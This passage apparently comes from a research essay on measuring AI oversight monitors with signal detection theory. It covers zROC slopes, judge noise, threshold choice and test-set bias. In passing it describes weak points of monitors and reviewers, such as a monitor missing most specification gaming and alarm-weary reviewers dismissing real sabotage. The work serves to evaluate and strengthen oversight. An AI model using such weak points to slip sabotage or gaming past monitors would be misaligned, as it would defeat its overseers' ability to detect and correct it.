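Suppose a judge scores a transcript separately for ten kinds of misbehaviour and reports the highest score. If the scores are independent and each bad transcript contains only one kind, the arithmetic is the same as for the sound monitor that reported the highest score of ten steps. That monitor's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 47%, compared with 75% for a single step, and its zROC slope was 0.80 instead of 1.00. The slope therefore depends partly on how many kinds of misbehaviour the judge looks for.

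A monitor can also be much better at detecting one kind of misalignment than another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to detect safety violations in code. It missed none in new examples of the same kind, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. This monitor would detect 91% of the positives in a test set with nine safety violations for each case of gaming, but only 23% if the proportions were reversed.

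Innocent work can also trigger alarms for more than one reason. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the checkers judged restaurant recommendations using customer reviews. When the reviews didn't identify the restaurant, the explanation given for about 60% of the false alarms was that it was unclear which restaurant the evidence was about. Labelling the reviews removed this explanation, but some checkers still rejected many correct recommendations. A single scale from accept to reject doesn't distinguish between being unable to confirm a recommendation and finding it wrong.

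Defenders of the theory can reply that it doesn't require the evidence itself to have one dimension. However many kinds of evidence x contains, the best ranking of cases uses one number, the likelihood ratio. With several kinds of misbehaviour, it is

LR(x) = Σ w_k LR_k(x)

where w_k is the share of positives that belong to kind k, and LR_k compares that kind with benign cases. This reply is correct, but the weights show its limit. If sabotage becomes more common relative to sycophancy, the best ranking changes, so no single score is best for every mix.

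The practical answer is to fit each kind of misbehaviour separately against the same benign transcripts, with shared thresholds but a separate mean and spread for each kind. It may also help to ask the judge about one kind at a time, which was the main method in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. This could reduce the halo effect, in which a grader who admires an essay's argument may also be too generous about its grammar. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely judges' scores for different traits moved together after allowing for the quality of the essays. The median was 0.19 on one set of essays, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where they had 0.53 and 0.59. Judges therefore seem no more prone to the halo effect than people, although these values depend too much on the calibration method to be compared across studies.

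Some evidence suggests that a model applies a similar standard to different kinds of case. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, models that approved harmful uses of tools more often also tended to approve more of the uses that slightly overshot the goal, with a correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. But most models approved the overshoots more readily than the harmful uses.

### 2. Normal distributions after rescaling

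An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. If an evaluator cubes every score and the threshold, the monitor flags the same cases. This holds for any other order-preserving change, so a skewed histogram alone doesn't refute the model.

For example, suppose that a probe's logits are normally distributed in both classes, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for benign transcripts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for misbehaving ones. After conversion to probabilities, the benign scores cluster near 0, and the misbehaving scores have two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98. The zROC is still a straight line with a slope of 0.75, but someone who saw only the histogram of probabilities might conclude that there were two kinds of misbehaviour, one of which the probe could not detect.

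An evaluator can always transform continuous scores, without changing their order, so that the negatives are exactly normal. The unequal-variance model assumes that the same transformation also makes the positives normal, in which case the zROC is straight. If the zROC bends by more than chance would explain, no such transformation works for both classes, and the model is wrong.

*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* defends normal distributions as the default for human examiners by appealing to their long use and to the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many small independent influences is approximately normal. The theorem gives some reason to expect normally distributed scores from a simple probe, whose logit is a weighted sum of thousands of activations. However, activations are not independent, and the normal approximation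 is much better in the middle of a distribution than at the extreme scores that matter at low false-alarm rates. The theorem gives little reason to expect normally distributed scores from an LLM judge that picks a whole number.

The model's assumptions probably fail for Gao's joint refusal monitor, because they imply a straight zROC and this monitor's seems to bend. A slight bend causes little error in estimates between thresholds that the evaluator has tested, but it can make estimates outside that range badly wrong.

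*Sensitivity or Criterion?* found that language models responded to the sign of the evidence and hardly at all to its size, and that a simple step function predicted their answers to new questions as well as a smooth curve did. This isn't evidence against the unequal-variance model, because the scores behind those answers could still be normal in both classes. The result does suggest that a judge may give serious and minor sabotage similar scores, so operators shouldn't assume that the highest score marks the most dangerous transcript.

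### 3. What the spread means

In people, the spread of a class comes from both differences between the items and internal noise, which makes the same person respond differently to the same item. *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* gives an example of item differences with tones. A drop from 1,000 to 988 Hz may sound like a bigger change than a rise to 1,012 Hz. If so, including both in a test adds to the variance already present within each direction of change.

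For a monitor, let the score of transcript i on run j be its average over many runs, mᵢ, plus a random error eᵢⱼ. Within each class,

Var(score) = Var(m) + Var(e)

The variance in a monitor's scores is the sum of item variance, which comes from differences between transcripts, and judge noise, which is variation in the scores given to the same transcript. A deterministic classifier gives the same transcript the same score every time, so its judge noise is zero. Psychologists have argued for decades about why memory strength varies more for studied items than for new ones, but if a deterministic classifier's scores show a similar difference in variance, judge noise can't be the cause.

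Psychologists separate the two terms with the double-pass method, which shows people the same items twice. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, the second half of each 50-trial block repeated the first half in a new order. The share of repeated trials on which people gave the same answer both times and the share of correct answers were enough to estimate the internal noise. *Forgetting in visual working memory* used a version of the method that works with confidence ratings.

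Judges are easier to study because evaluators can simply run them again. If S₁ and S₂ are the scores from two runs on the same transcripts, then

judge noise = ½ × average of (S₁ − S₂)²

item variance = covariance of S₁ and S₂

These formulas assume that errors on the two runs are independent. The evaluator should apply them to each class separately, on a scale where the scores are roughly normal, because stretching part of the scale enlarges the differences there.

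With only a single run, it would be impossible to tell the two judges below apart, because both have means 1.85 apart and a zROC slope of 0.71. The uneven judge is the one from the earlier averaging example.

| | Uneven judge | Wavering judge |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives: item variance + noise | 0.6 + 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 |
| Positives: item variance + noise | 1.6 + 0.4 | 0.6 + 1.4 |
| One run: slope, AUROC | 0.71, 0.86 | 0.71, 0.86 |
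| Average of many runs: slope, AUROC | 0.61, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| Detection at a 10% false-alarm rate, one run | 66% | 66% |
| Detection at 10%, average of many runs | 75% | 87% |

A zROC slope below 1 can arise because a judge consistently finds some misbehaviour much harder to recognise than the rest, or because its scores for the same misbehaviour vary between runs. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second kind of variation. The slope therefore doesn't show that a judge has blind spots unless the evaluator has run it at least twice on the same cases.

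How much a judge's verdicts vary between runs depends on the judge and the case. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. Each judge chose the same answer every time on at least eight questions, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. Some of this variation may come from a preference for whichever answer came first, because Yagubyan changed the order between runs. A monitor's verdicts would probably vary less on a typical test set, because Yagubyan chose the answers to be similar in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

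Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make every judge deterministic. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at that setting. The share of verdicts that flipped was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark but reached nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the flips come from how cloud servers batch calculations but did not isolate the cause. The judges compared pairs of chat answers, so the figures may differ for suspicion scores.

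Repeated runs also don't reveal how much the scores depend on the choice of judge or prompt. Zhu points out that this can't be estimated from one judge with one prompt. Yagubyan found that an equivalent rewording changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judges as between runs of one judge. Some of the variation between judges was a constant offset, which has the same effect as moving the threshold and leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The rest is part of the monitor for an operator who deploys one judge with one prompt, but it is noise for someone using results from one judge to draw conclusions about LLM judges in general.

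### 4. Moving the threshold without changing the evidence

This premise holds automatically when the score is stored, because changing the threshold doesn't change the score. A threshold of 80 flags a transcript with a score of 83, but a threshold of 85 doesn't. This is true whether the score came from a probe, a trained classifier or a judge. One exception is a monitor that blocks actions while the agent is still working. Lowering its threshold changes what the agent does next, so old logs can't show exactly what would have happened.

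Rewording a judge's prompt is different because the judge rereads every transcript with new instructions, which may make it stricter, direct its attention elsewhere, or both. When Yang and colleagues asked judges to quote evidence, misses fell noticeably and false alarms rose sharply for safety violations, but little changed for sycophancy and bias. They suggest that safety violations often contain a passage that a judge can quote, whereas sycophancy tends to be spread over a whole response. If so, the request changed what the judges looked for as well as how readily they raised an alarm.

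Small changes in wording can also affect comparisons between models. *Represented but misread* found that post-training changed d′ by an average of 0.43 in either direction, but placing the question before the text instead of after it altered that measured change by 0.30 on average. Temperature is no better as a substitute for a threshold, since raising it changed the models' answers in the trivia experiment.

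In the base-rate experiment, the criterion moved much more than sensitivity did on average, which is some evidence that rewording a prompt mainly moves the threshold. An operator needs to know whether this holds for their own judge and prompt, and can check by scoring the same transcripts with the original and reworded prompts. If rewording only moved the threshold, the two prompts will rank the transcripts almost as similarly as two runs of the same prompt do. Equal AUROCs aren't enough to show this, because the two prompts could misrank different transcripts equally often.

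### 5. Independent cases

The ROC curve itself doesn't require independent cases, but the usual confidence intervals do. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 transcripts, 20 from each of 50 tasks, and that results within a task have a correlation of ρ = 0.2. The variance of an average rate is then larger than the usual formula gives, by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

so the 1,000 transcripts are worth about 208 independent ones. A judge's errors can cluster even more narrowly. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

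Resampling whole tasks works well when there are enough of them. Chen and colleagues resampled their recommendation tasks this way and treated three runs on the same prompt as repeated measurements. But their 4,551 judgments came from only 19 tasks, and we can't learn from any statistical method how the checkers would behave on kinds of task not included in the 19.

A test also usually uses one judge for all its cases. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds error that more items don't reduce. An evaluator who wants to know how well judges in general detect sabotage therefore needs more judges, not just more transcripts.

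Dependence between cases also matters after deployment. If a company runs 10,000 benign trajectories a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers should expect an average of ten false alarms a day. But suppose the trajectories come in batches of 100 near-copies, and the monitor flags either a whole batch or none of it. Reviewers would then see no false alarms on about 90% of days, and usually 100 on the others. A team that can read 20 transcripts a day could handle ten daily false alarms but would fall behind when a batch of 100 arrived, even though the false-alarm rate is the same.

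### 6. Test positives and real misbehaviour

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found that measured miss rates vary widely with how evaluators produced the test positives. So d′, d_a and the slope always describe a monitor together with a test set.

The source of the text matters even for a detector that reads activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a lie detector trained on text from frontier models had a lower AUROC on the outputs of the model under training. Sensitivity can also change sign. In *Represented but misread*, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the model came to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

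The way evaluators select positives can change the slope too. In AutoMonitor-Bench, a response counted as specification gaming only if two experts agreed that it was, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out doubtful cases. Suppose negatives have a standard deviation of 1, and all real positives have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the experts' disagreements remove the lowest-scoring quarter of positives, the rest have a mean of 2.64 and a standard deviation of 1.10. The slope, which is the negatives' standard deviation divided by the positives', rises from 0.67 to 0.91. The monitor then looks more sensitive than it is, and the two standard deviations look closer to equal than they are. This example assumes that the experts and the monitor find the same cases difficult, which won't be exactly true.

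The criterion c is even less portable, because it measures the threshold from a midpoint that depends on the positives. With equal spreads, a threshold two standard deviations above the negatives' mean gives c = 0.5 if the positives' mean is 3, and c = 1.5 if it is 1. The monitor and its false-alarm rate of 2.3% are the same in both cases. Operators should therefore describe a monitor's setting by its threshold and false-alarm rate instead of c.

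AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate depend on the test positives in the same way, so these problems aren't specific to signal detection theory. Negatives are easier to get, since a company can take them from its own traffic. It can then measure false alarms under real conditions, even if its estimate of the detection rate still depends on invented examples of sabotage.

### If the scores are visible, why infer a hidden distribution?

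Psychologists have to infer the distribution of memory strength because they can't observe it, whereas a monitor's scores can be read from a log file. *Represented but misread* makes a similar contrast between people, whose use of the available cues researchers can only infer, and open language models, whose every internal state they can record and replace. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* also notes that its measure of evidence, the log-probability of an answer, is directly observable. An evaluator with plenty of scores could simply draw the ROC curve and read off the rates.

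This objection holds for one use of the theory, estimating the detection rate at a threshold the data already cover. If a probe has scored 10,000 benign transcripts, about 100 of them lie above the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The evaluator can count the positives above that threshold without assuming anything about the score distributions. A fitted curve would add little there and could make the estimate worse.

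However, the theory can be used without assuming anything hidden. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* uses it to describe performance, not to explain how language models think. On this view, the slope summarises two visible sets of scores, much as an average summarises one. This summary is useful when there are few positives, or when two monitors score on different scales. The scores in a log are also only a sample, so we still have to estimate what the next million will look like.

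Visible scores make the theory easier to test, because an evaluator can store them, move the threshold, recalculate d′ or d_a each time, and see whether it stays the same. Levi and colleagues used simulations because nobody can check a measure of human sensitivity against a person's true sensitivity.

### Four types of monitor

The model often describes probes and classifiers with continuous scores fairly well, but evaluators seldom need it. Each transcript gets a single score, the threshold can be set anywhere, and all the variation in scores comes from differences between transcripts. Evaluators can easily check whether the zROC is straight. They should report the measured curve first, then add the slope to describe how quickly detection falls as the threshold rises. They need the fitted model mainly when they have only a few dozen examples of some kind of misbehaviour. If the zROC clearly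 bends, they should look for separate groups of cases instead of reporting a single slope.

The model is more useful for judges with coarse scores, because d_a usually stays the same when the judge becomes stricter, whereas the area under straight lines joining the ROC points changes. To use d_a, the evaluator needs at least four score levels with plenty of transcripts in each, because four levels give three thresholds, the minimum for detecting a bend in the z-ROC. The prompt has to stay fixed, and the judge should score each transcript at least twice so that the evaluator doesn't mistake inconsistent scoring for misalignment that the judge consistently misses.

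When a judge answers only yes or no, its detection and false-alarm rates don't determine the slope, so the evaluator has to assume one to calculate sensitivity. Suppose that a new prompt raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. If the slope is 1, d_a falls from 1.90 to 1.68 and the new prompt seems worse. If the slope is 0.5, d_a rises from 1.36 to 1.60 and it seems better. The evaluator should report both rates, and claim a change in sensitivity only if d_a moves in the same direction at every plausible slope. Reading the token probabilities, where possible, would avoid the problem.

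Psychologists developed the unequal-variance model for human observers, and the distribution it assumes can't be observed directly in human reviewers. The slopes of about 0.5 to 0.6 that Sterchi and colleagues report for baggage screening are a reasonable first guess for people who read transcripts, but a company could measure its own reviewers' slopes by asking for confidence ratings. It could also check the reviewers' consistency by putting some transcripts in the queue twice.

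A company can't set a reviewer's threshold as a number. Sterchi and colleagues describe experiments in which people found a smaller share of the prohibited items, and also raised fewer false alarms, when such items were rare. Reviewers of a monitor's alarms could react the same way if lowering the monitor's threshold made true alarms rarer among those they review. If one trajectory in 10,000 is bad, raising the patchy monitor's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increases its detection rate from 33% to 53%, but it also increases the number of false alarms for each true one from about 31 to about 190. Reviewers who find almost nothing in the longer queue may start to dismiss real sabotage, and the company could lose some of the extra detections.
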